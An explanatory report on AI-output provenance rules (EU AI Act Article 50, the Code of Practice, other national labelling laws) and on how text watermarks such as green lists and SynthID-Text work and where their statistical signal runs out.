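# Why oversight of AI lags on text, code and agent actions

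## The claim, and what it means to verify an AI output

Generative AI systems produce pictures, audio, video, text and code. Some, called agents, also send e-mails, fill in forms and make purchases without a person approving each step. As this output spread, governments and AI companies wrote rules and built tools to distinguish it from what people make, and they have made the most progress with pictures, audio and video.

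The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI outputs unevenly. Article 50 requires companies that offer image generators to mark the pictures in a form that software can read. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code and an agent's web requests from this duty. If a model draws a picture of a fake bank login page, the picture must carry a mark, but the code for a working copy need not, and neither must the web request an agent sends to put that copy online. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to systems already on the market, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions.

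One explanation is that oversight lags where checking is hardest, because regulators and companies cover what they know how to test and leave the rest for later. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "checking" means.

### Modality, oversight and coverage

The modality of an AI output is the form it takes: image, audio, video, text, code or action. The European Commission lists only audio, image, video and text, and treats that list as exhaustive. It defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret. Most programs would fit this definition, so the Commission needs a separate exclusion for code. Separating text from code makes sense because a person reads an essay while a machine executes a program, so the two can do different kinds of harm.

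An agent action is a step that an AI system takes in the world, such as a web request, a purchase or a form submission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes the action from the model's output and the agent's decision. A model may generate a command to delete a folder, and the software around it may adopt that command as the next step, but the folder is deleted only when the command runs. EU law has no separate category for agents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Commission's help desk for the AI Act considers the general definition of an AI system broad enough to cover them.

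An oversight regime is the set of rules, tools and institutions through which people other than the user can learn about AI output and respond to it. It may rest on law or company policy. Its coverage of a modality depends on whether a rule or deployed tool applies to that modality and how demanding it is. A modality can therefore be formally covered but have little oversight in practice.

### Four questions under one word

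Suppose a contractor delivers a script to a company, and the script copies customer records to an outside server every night. The company could ask whether an AI system wrote or altered the script, which is an origin check. It could ask who was behind it: the contractor, a subcontractor, or someone who broke into the contractor's account. It could run a behaviour check to find out what the script does and whether that is safe, as it would want to for a human programmer's script. Finally, it could ask whether anyone meant to deceive, since nightly copying may be a backup or a theft depending on what the two sides agreed.

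People use "verify" for all four questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others. Marks under Article 50 concern only the content's origin. The European Commission writes that the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". It adds that a label doesn't affect whether the content is legal, so a labelled deepfake (a realistic fake of a person, place or event) can still break criminal or trademark law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that nobody can trace its text watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat.

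Verifying an item's origin can mean checking whether any AI system made it or whether a particular company's system did. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of the mark in its generated pictures, treats establishing provenance as a separate task from detecting AI content, and one that even a reliable detector would not necessarily accomplish. Checking only for Google's mark can leave open whether AI made a picture, since a picture without the mark may come from a camera or from someone else's model.

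Anthropic's watermark is evidence that Claude had a part in a text, but it doesn't show how large a part. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. EU law exempts grammar correction and translation from the marking duty, so the mark can appear where the law doesn't require one.

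### Ways to test where something came from

There are four main ways to run an origin check. The first three depend on the provider, the company that offers the AI system.

A watermark is a hidden statistical or signal pattern that the provider's system places in content while generating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual forms: slight biases in word choice for text, subtle pixel patterns for images and video, and patterns in the sound wave for audio. Someone with the right key can look for the pattern later. Because the pattern is part of the content, copies carry it too, and Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive copying and pasting and perhaps some editing. The pattern's maximum strength depends on entropy, which is how much real choice the model has over its next word.

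Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that Adobe founded. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, call such signatures and AI watermarks functional opposites because a signature should break if someone alters the document, while a watermark should survive. Anyone can remove the whole record, and social media platforms routinely do so on upload, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Even if the record is intact, a valid signature does not by itself establish that the recorded history is true or complete, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of text detection, points out.

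Provider logging doesn't change the content. The company stores its outputs, or short fingerprints computed from them, and compares a disputed item with what it has stored. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 50. According to a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the Code calls for signed metadata and hidden watermarks and makes fingerprinting or logging optional. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives text as a case where logs could be useful, since metadata and watermarks may both be unreliable there. The obvious drawback is that someone has to keep a record of what people generated.

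A detector is a program that guesses from the content alone, without a key or a mark, whether AI made it. Developers train a model to match human material as closely as they can, and a detector relies on the traces left where the match is imperfect. That puts developers and detectors in competition, as Susser and colleagues observe, whereas a watermark is a joint effort between provider and checker. Because a detector needs nobody's cooperation, it is the only one of the four methods that can offer any evidence about unmarked text from a model that someone runs at home.

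(An author can also simply declare that AI helped. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) keeps declarations apart from both detection and authenticity records, and rightly, because a declaration is testimony.)

Any test for AI-made items can produce false positives, where it flags a human-made item as AI-made, and false negatives, where it misses an AI-made item. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of AI-made items that it flags. The probability that a flagged item came from AI depends on both rates and on how common AI-made items are among the items tested.

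The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how many essays AI wrote. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a test with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged students would have written their own work. If AI wrote 500 of the essays, the same test would flag 450 AI essays and 25 human ones, and only about one in twenty flagged students would be innocent. Susser and colleagues worry that people will misread such results. A professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing synthetic content may well conclude too confidently that the student cheated. The researchers would rather use watermarks to estimate how much AI text a whole university or platform contains, for which a weak signal can be good enough.

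Watermarks offer one statistical guarantee that detectors lack. The checker knows which pattern to look for and can calculate how often unmarked content would match it by chance, so the scheme can be designed to keep the false-positive rate low. This does not protect against forgery, which means making content appear to carry a provider's mark when the provider's system did not produce it in that form. Most current schemes use the same key to write and read the mark, so, as Susser and colleagues warn, anyone who holds the watermark detector can also produce marked text.

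### Some hard cases

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is an image file containing text. It has no image watermark because no image generator made it, and it lacks any metadata from the original document because the screenshot is a new file. The text watermark is in the choice of words, however, so anyone who types them out can still test for it. It makes most sense to treat the screenshot as a copy of a text output, and so to define modality by what the AI system produced, whatever type of file it ends up in.

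Comments in a program are ordinary sentences that programmers read and the machine ignores. They fit the Commission's definition of text, yet the Commission excludes them where they form an integral part of the code. The law firm William Fry thinks the marking duty probably doesn't cover comments but does cover separate documentation, though it cautions that the exact boundary is uncertain. On that reading, if a model wrote the same explanation in a code comment and in the user manual, only the manual would fall under the duty.

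A configuration file holds a program's settings, often in words and numbers that anyone can follow. The Commission leaves out configuration files in the common YAML and JSON formats. They belong with code because they take effect when a machine acts on them. Their effect matters much more than their origin, since one wrong setting can expose a customer database to the internet no matter who typed it. A single setting is also too short to hold a watermark.

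When an agent sends an e-mail, different parts of Article 50 cover the text and the act of sending it. The text needs a mark, like other text, unless it is very short. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, puts the threshold at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 words, in remarks that Uuk relays. For the act of sending, agents that deal with people must disclose that they are artificial and, going beyond the message's origin, on whose behalf they act. The European Commission offers an AI label at the top of the e-mail as one way to disclose that the sender is artificial.

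The marking duty may cover only part of a form submission. Ticking boxes and pressing "submit" are browser actions, which need no mark. But if the form has a free-text field and a clerk reads what the agent wrote there, the agent has also produced text for a human reader, and the duty covers that text. It is less clear whether the agent must also tell the clerk that it is an AI, because the Commission ties that duty to a two-way exchange and many forms allow none.

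### The argument in four premises

The claim that oversight lags where checking is hardest can now take the form of an argument:

1. Coverage is uneven across modalities. Rules and deployed tools apply most fully to images, audio and video, later and more weakly to text, and often not at all to code and agent actions.
2. Ease of verification is uneven in the same order.
3. Misuse does not follow that order. People do serious harm with text, code and agents as well as with fake pictures and voices.
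4. The difficulty of verification explains the uneven coverage.

Premise 2 is plausible only for origin checks. The ranking has technical support there, since Susser and colleagues rate images, audio and video as easier to watermark than text, and stories as easier than code. The ranking may well differ for behaviour checks. The company in the earlier example can run the contractor's script on an isolated machine and watch where the records go, which is impossible with an essay. The claim that code is hard to verify is therefore about finding out where code came from, and it may be false if applied to what code does.

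Premise 3 addresses a rival explanation. If nearly all misuse involved pictures and voices, that alone would explain why regulators began with them, without reference to the difficulty of verification.

Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to challenge, because two rankings can match without one causing the other. The European Commission gives a different reason for its exclusions from the marking duty. The duty is meant to help people recognise AI content and avoid deception, and output that people do not perceive or interpret is irrelevant to that aim. This reason would exclude most code even if code were easy to mark.

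The claim that governments should close the gap needs its own defence, because someone who accepts all four premises can still deny it. A mark on the contractor's script would show the company the script's origin but nothing about the theft. Marking can also lead to false accusations and, as Susser and colleagues add, the complacency that comes from an easy fix. A defender has to show that knowing the origin of a program or an action would help somebody prevent or trace harm, and would do so better than inspecting what the program does or restricting what the agent can access. The case looks easier to make for agents than for code, since a clerk who receives a request has an ordinary interest in knowing whether a person or a machine sent it, and on whose behalf.

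## Which outputs the rules and the deployed tools cover

Three duties in Article 50 are relevant to the first premise. Paragraph 1 requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Paragraph 4 requires deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use an AI system, to put a visible label on deepfakes and some published text. The marking duty follows the order the premise predicts, from pictures down to code, but the duty to disclose an AI system doesn't, because it depends on whether a person is interacting with the system, whatever form the output takes.

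### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Paragraph 1 applies to AI systems meant for direct, two-way exchanges with people. The European Commission says it covers chatbots, voice assistants, social media bots and coding agents, among others. Spam filters and tools that complete a programmer's half-typed line are not covered because people don't converse with them. Providers also need not give the notice where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI.

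Agents make the duty harder to apply because a provider cannot know in advance whom an agent will contact. An agent told to find a plumber may read websites, exchange messages with one firm's booking software and telephone another firm, and only the call puts it in contact with a person. Where a provider cannot predict such contact, the Commission expects the provider to design and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent should also identify itself to its user at key steps, for example when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output.

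A plumber who gets a call from an AI agent should also be told whom it is calling for, but has no way to check what the agent says, because providers may choose any suitable way to disclose and a spoken or written notice contains nothing to verify. An agent doesn't have to announce itself to outsiders when there is nobody at the other end, such as when it queries a server or deletes a file.

### Marking the content itself

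Under paragraph 2, a report or chart that an agent produces for a human reader needs a mark. The agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests do not need one. Messages between agents are exempt as long as no person sees them. Single words, image captions and interface labels are also exempt. A film or game studio has to mark only the finished product, not its working material.

The Commission argues for these limits on the grounds that the duty is meant to prevent deception and so does not cover content "not intended to be interpreted, verified or acted upon by natural persons". It does not cite difficulty of detection as a reason for leaving out code and agent actions.

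This justification suits web requests, which normally only a server reads, better than it suits source code. A programmer who reviews a colleague's AI-written changes to a banking app interprets them, verifies them and acts on them. The Commission still excludes the changes because they are intended to run on a computer. The reviewer might well want to know where the code came from, but Article 50 gives the reviewer no right to a mark.

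It is less clear how the rules apply to web pages. The Commission treats markup languages as source code, and HTML, the language of web pages, is one of them. But the Code of Practice gives text inside an HTML file as an example of text that needs marking. Together, the two documents suggest that the sentences a visitor reads need a mark but the tags around them do not. The sentences on a fake bank login page would probably be too short to need one, because the Code sets a minimum length.

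Difficulty does matter for how good a mark has to be. Article 50 sets four standards for a mark and the tool that reads it:

- They must be effective, so that people can use them to tell AI content from other content.
- They must be reliable, which means accurate on unaltered content.
- They must be robust, which means still accurate after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks.
- They must be interoperable, so that a check works across different companies' systems.

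Providers have to meet these standards only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A company cannot cite its own lack of money or staff, because the European Commission treats feasibility as objective. But no company has to use a technique that doesn't exist yet or isn't on the market. The rules cover text, which is hard to mark well, so this clause may allow a mark on text that would be too weak for a picture.

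In a few cases, cost or difficulty removes part of the duty. The maker of a car navigation system can rely on metadata alone if the output cannot leave the car. Strictly technical documents that stay inside a company and reach only a fixed group of professionals need no mark, because marking them would do little for public trust. Live, unrecorded content in a video game may go unmarked if marking is not feasible and players know that AI generates it.

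The duty also depends on there being a provider. Article 50 applies to AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not directly to the models inside them. The Commission only encourages model makers to build marking in. A firm that modifies an open model and offers a chatbot under its own name becomes a provider and has to mark the chatbot's output. If someone runs the same model at home, it is much less clear who would have to mark its output.

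National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems from companies that also provide the underlying model, as Anthropic does with Claude, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

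### What the Code of Practice asks of text

The Code came out in June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate proof of compliance. A company that prefers its own methods has to show they are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case. According to the Commission's list, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

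Signatories promise at least two layers of marking for images, audio and video: digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. They promise the same for text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document. "Free-form" text, such as a chatbot's reply in a chat window, needs only the watermark because it has nowhere to put metadata. An essay that a chatbot exports as a PDF therefore needs both marks, but pasting its text into an e-mail leaves only the watermark.

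The exemption for text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), unlike the one for source code, rests on technical difficulty. The Code's drafters judge that current methods reach a basic level of reliability at about that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. For now, the exemption leaves a large gap, because most text messages, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than this, as are many scam e-mails. Among images, only icon-sized graphics have a comparable exemption.

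Signatories must also provide a tool that lets people check for the marks. It must be free for most users, and open to the general public if the content may reach them. Free-form text is again an exception, because its watermark is less reliable and may produce misleading results. A company may restrict the text part of the tool to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations. The restriction is meant to end once better methods become standard.

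There are good reasons for this restriction. Untrained people who rely on a weak signal make false accusations, as Susser and colleagues warn, and anyone who wants to remove a watermark could use an open tool to keep editing the text until the tool no longer detects it. But the restriction also makes the public rely on intermediaries. A tenant who suspects that an AI system wrote an eviction letter cannot test it, though a local newspaper perhaps could.

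Signatories to the Code have to demonstrate low error rates, but the Code sets no maximum. Until recognised tests exist, companies can use their own. Marks should survive paraphrasing, word substitution, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning, as far as is technically feasible. Because of this qualification, a regulator who found that a text watermark failed after light paraphrasing would have to decide whether the provider could have done better.

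Companies may also use two supporting methods, logging their outputs and offering detectors that work without a mark. A log alone is not enough, and the drafters did not consider such detectors mature enough to meet the legal standards. A company that offers such a detector may restrict its results to verified experts.

For now, anyone who wants to know whether AI made something may have to try different companies' detectors one by one. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together to some degree. One option is a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read and that shows which company's detector to use. Another is a detector that several companies share.

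### Visible labels for deepfakes and published text

Paragraph 4 adds labels that people can see or hear, because a hidden mark doesn't help readers who never look for it. It treats text more leniently than other kinds of output. A deployer that makes a deepfake, which by definition is an image, audio recording or video, must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

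The European Commission gives examples of which AI-generated text needs a label. A weather service that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it, and so must a newspaper that posts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, since nobody has published it.

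Even public-interest text can go without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to cover the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

EU law exempts AI-written text from labelling if it has been thoroughly edited and a publisher takes responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no such exception, only a lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. If a newspaper publishes an AI-written article on the mayor's budget with a realistic AI-made video of the mayor presenting it, the video needs a label even if the article has been edited thoroughly enough to go without one.

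The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) criticises the combined effect of paragraphs 2 and 4. Under them, a wholly synthetic article can reach readers without a label, while text that a person wrote and Claude only translated contains a hidden mark. But the two duties serve different people. Labels are for readers, who may care more about whether someone checked the facts than about who drafted the sentences, while marks are for anyone who wants to investigate the text later. The provider must still apply a mark when an editor has approved the text.

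Paragraph 4 does not cover purely personal use in any modality. The European Commission confirms that someone who makes deepfakes as a hobby and posts them on social media has no duty to label them. The provider of the tool still has to mark them.

### Labelling laws outside the EU

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, code or agent actions, which makes it a clearer example of the oversight gap than EU law. Its duties for AI providers took effect in August 2026 and apply to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and run a free public detection tool. Starting in January 2027, amendments from 2025 will require large online platforms to tell users when content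 carries provenance data.

An older Californian law covers a little of what the Act omits. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Like Article 50(1), it regulates the interaction and doesn't require the text itself to be marked.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, explicitly cover text, along with images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers of chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice to the text or to the interface around it. They must also put a hidden label in file metadata, while watermarks are only encouraged. Users can request output without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

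China's rules cover AI-written text without solving the problem of detecting it. They rely on a line telling readers that AI wrote the text, which is easy to add. Anyone can also delete the line, and China prohibits malicious removal to discourage this. The EU wants a mark that stays in the text when someone copies it, so it has to deal with minimum text lengths and detection error rates.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers text. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must indicate that its output comes from AI. They must give a clearer notice for sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from real ones. India's February 2026 rules on "synthetically generated information" apply to audio and visual material that looks or sounds authentic, and leave out text.

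| Law | Images, audio and video | Text | Source code | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1): disclosure of AI | In an exchange with a person | In an exchange with a person | No separate duty | When the agent deals with a person |
| EU, Article 50(2): hidden marks | Yes | Yes; under the Code, not below 200 tokens | No | Only for content that people perceive |
| EU, Article 50(4): visible labels | Deepfakes | Public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | No | No |
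| California, AI Transparency Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| China, labelling measures | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, with clearer notice for realistic content | Yes | Not named | Advance notice that a product uses AI |
| India, rules of February 2026 | Realistic content | No | No | No |

The first premise is therefore right about pictures, sound and code. All of these laws cover pictures and sound in some form, and none requires a mark on source code. Governments differ on text, more because of the kind of label they require than because of when they began. Agents don't clearly rank last, because the EU regulates their contact with people, though it doesn't require marks on the rest of what they do.

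### Who marks what, and who can check

OpenAI marked pictures first, then audio, and left text for last, as the premise predicts. It began attaching C2PA metadata to pictures in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It added Google's SynthID watermark to pictures in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July. In August it still described marking text as a goal for when standards and tools had matured, The Next Web reported.

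OpenAI announced its plan to watermark text on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, where it calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the plan covers text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only in the EU. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that watermarking would start within weeks of the announcement.

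Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models have to turn on the text watermark themselves. A firm that sells a chatbot in the EU under its own name is the provider under Article 50, so it could be in breach if it forgets to do this. Images come already marked, according to OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act*.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company watermarks text from supported models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The Next Web reports that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August, but Anthropic's own post of 14 August says that future models will contain the watermark, and the company's account is more reliable.

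The transition for older models was still incomplete in early November. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists three kinds of marking: watermarks in text from its own products, watermarks in text that customers obtain through cloud companies such as Amazon, and C2PA metadata in files. The newest models have all three, but four older ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still had only one. With Sonnet 4.6, the text watermark may fail if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

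Claude is a partial exception to the lag on text. Its text has a watermark, while its image files have C2PA metadata, which a screenshot removes. The text watermark also applies to output from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although EU law does not require a mark on source code. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than prose does.

Google developed the watermarking method that Anthropic uses. According to The Next Web, Google has applied it to text from its Gemini models since 2024, a year after SynthID began with pictures, but by mid-August had not introduced text marking for the European rules. Google signed the Code in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as the company's partners in its work on transparency across platforms. Their cooperation could simplify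 checking, because a shared watermarking method is easier to build into a common tool.

The public can check pictures much more easily than text. Anyone can upload a picture or a supported audio file to OpenAI's verification page, which looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID. If neither is found, the page gives no verdict, since the marks may have been lost. Anthropic has a free checker for the metadata in Claude's files, and Google lets people ask the Gemini app whether a picture contains Google's watermark.

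Anthropic offers its text watermark detector only as a private preview. Eligible users are roughly the experts that the Code lists, plus businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. OpenAI is starting with researchers. Both companies are using the exception that the Code allows.

Bill Gurley, a technology investor, objected that if Anthropic alone can read the mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Giving outside experts access partly addresses this, but they still have to trust a detector that the company runs. Published error rates would help, but as of mid-August The Next Web had found none from Anthropic. OpenAI has been more open. Rijo reports that its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a false-positive target of 1%. It would therefore miss about one in five unedited passages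 even at the length where the Code's duty begins.

Outputs can also go largely unmarked even when rules and working techniques exist for them. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice and Implications under the new EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 18%. Article 50 did not yet apply, so these figures are little evidence of compliance today. But most of the generators lacked adequate marking when it was not yet required, even though C2PA and image watermarks were already available.

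That result is evidence against a simple version of the argument, that companies mark whatever is easy to mark. The timing of text marking is also evidence against it. Google published its method in 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI adopted text watermarks only in the second half of 2026, as the EU's deadlines arrived. Both give the AI Act as their reason.

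## How text is watermarked and where the signal runs out

Anthropic and OpenAI have to watermark text in the EU, but a sentence with only one sensible wording has no room for a watermark. This is why 200 tokens can be enough to detect a watermark in an essay but far too few in a list of facts, where there are fewer ways to word each sentence.

### How a model picks a word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain about 250,000 tokens, as Raschka explains in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token at random, and adds that token to the text. Then the process repeats.

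After "The capital of Germany is", a language model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Berlin". In a simplified example, Raschka drew the next word 10,000 times and got "Berlin" 9,997 times. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" may be about equally likely, and a random number determines which one appears.

Most text watermarks change only this random draw, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model. But the provider must apply the mark while the model is writing, because nobody can add it to finished text (Puccetti, 2026, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission). Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave out the marking step. Developers can make the mark harder to leave out by building it into the model's parameters, but Puccetti finds that the signal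 is then weaker and takes longer texts to detect.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed biasing the random choice of each token towards a secret part of the vocabulary. Before choosing each token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to make a new split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The software then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token, so green tokens come up more often.

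A strict version of the method would forbid red tokens. If "a" and "the" were both red, the model could not use either word, even where the grammar required one. The softer version only makes red tokens less likely, so the model can still use one when nothing else fits.

To test a text, the checker needs the key and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but not the model. The checker recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Writers who don't know the lists pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while a watermarked text should have more.

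Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the software adds 2 to each green token's score, which multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are tied and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But half the time both words are the same colour and the boost favours neither, so across such ties the model picks a green token about 69% of the time on average. If "Berlin" starts with a probability of 99.9% and is red, boosting its green rivals only lowers that to about 99.6%. The model almost always writes "Berlin" whatever its colour, so that token gives the checker almost no evidence of a watermark.

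### Keyed randomness and the tournament

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that keeps the probabilities and replaces the source of randomness. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the word with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that word.

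Say "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Each word's score is its number raised to the power of 1 divided by its probability. "Overcast" scores about 0.32 and "grey" about 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many different keys, each word is still chosen as often as its probability requires. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers, and a checker with the key can recompute the numbers for a whole text and see whether they are higher than chance would make them. If "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, every rival's number is raised to a power of at least 1,000, which brings almost any of them close to zero. The model then writes "Berlin" whether its number is high or low, so the token is no evidence of a watermark.

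Anthropic compares keyed randomness to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as varied as dice rolls would make them, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out that they came from its digits.

Claude's watermark belongs to the same family. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each word by tournament. In Puccetti's example with three green lists, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. The first list cuts them to four, the second to two, and the third to one. In each match a green word beats a red one, and chance decides between two words of the same colour. The checker can then test every word against three lists instead of one, which gives more evidence per word. If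 all eight candidates are "Berlin", the software will choose "Berlin" whatever the lists contain.

Every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities, so the method doesn't push Claude towards words it could not have produced without the watermark. Google tested whether watermarking lowers quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other users' ratings. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

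### Counting green words

The green-list method has the simplest test. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, G the number that are green, and γ the share of green tokens that chance would produce. The test computes a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically strays from that prediction by luck. A z-score of 4 means the text has four standard deviations more green tokens than expected. About 1 in 32,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

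Puccetti illustrates the test with two computer-written passages about turtles. The unmarked passage had 51 green tokens out of 91 and a z-score of 1.15. The marked passage had 72 out of 100 and a z-score of 4.4. With the threshold at 4, only the marked passage counts as watermarked.

A watermark is harder to detect in a shorter text. Suppose half the tokens would be green by chance and the watermark raises this to 65%, whatever the text's length. A 200-token text then has 130 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. A 25-token text has about 16 green tokens, compared with 12.5 expected by chance, and z is only 1.5. About 1 in 15 unmarked texts would score at least that high.

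The length a checker needs also depends on how many false accusations are acceptable. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a z-score of about 2.3. Text that is 65% green reaches that score at about 60 tokens on average. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want to misattribute fewer than one in a million human texts, which takes a z-score of about 4.8 and about 250 tokens. At these lengths, only about half of the marked texts would be detected, because the other half score below the average.

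A stronger watermark can be detected in a shorter text. If 90% of the tokens were green, a 25-token text would have a z-score of 4. But the model would then have to pick green tokens in many places where a red one fits better, which would make the prose worse.

Combining texts is another way to get enough tokens. Eight product reviews of 25 tokens each contain 200 tokens, so a platform that suspects an account of posting AI-written reviews could test them as a group and reach a score of 4.2. This only works if the AI-written reviews all carry the same watermark. A positive result shows that the account used AI, but not which reviews the AI wrote.

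### Entropy as the limit

These calculations assume that every token leaves the model some choice. If only a quarter do and the rest are like "Berlin", then 65% of that quarter and 50% of the rest are green, which makes the text just under 54% green. At 200 tokens, the z-score falls from 4.2 to about 1.1, which roughly one in seven unmarked texts would reach. Reaching 4.2 again takes about 3,200 tokens, or 16 times as many. If only a tenth of the tokens leave a choice, the text has to be 100 times as long, because the required length grows with the inverse square of that share.

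Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure entropy with a quantity they call spike entropy. It adds up p / (1 + mp) over all the tokens the model could write next, where p is each token's probability and m is a constant. With m set to 1, a position with only one possible token scores 0.5, a two-way tie scores 0.67 and a ten-way tie scores 0.91. They prove that the expected number of green tokens in a text has a lower bound proportional to the text's average spike entropy. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) gives "Obama" after "Barack" as an example of a position where the mark has little effect.

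Factual writing has many positions where only one word can follow. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". An encyclopedia entry full of names, dates and formulas may therefore have a much weaker watermark than a short story of the same length.

Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark, which can only affect the words Claude changes. If a person writes a 1,000-token essay and Claude corrects 30 tokens, a watermark that makes 65% of those corrections green raises the z-score by about 0.3, far too little to detect. If Claude translates the essay instead, it chooses every word, and the same share of green tokens would give a z-score of about 9.5. Anthropic's detector is therefore likely to miss a light proofread and flag a translation, even though the ideas in both are the author's.

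Users' settings can also reduce entropy. The temperature setting controls how evenly the model spreads its choices among tokens. At zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so keyed randomness can't affect the choice. Anthropic's warning about changed settings applies to six older Claude models.

Even for Claude, a negative result is weak evidence that the model didn't write the text, because a text can be too short or too factual for the mark to register. Anthropic says its test can't confirm that a person wrote a text.

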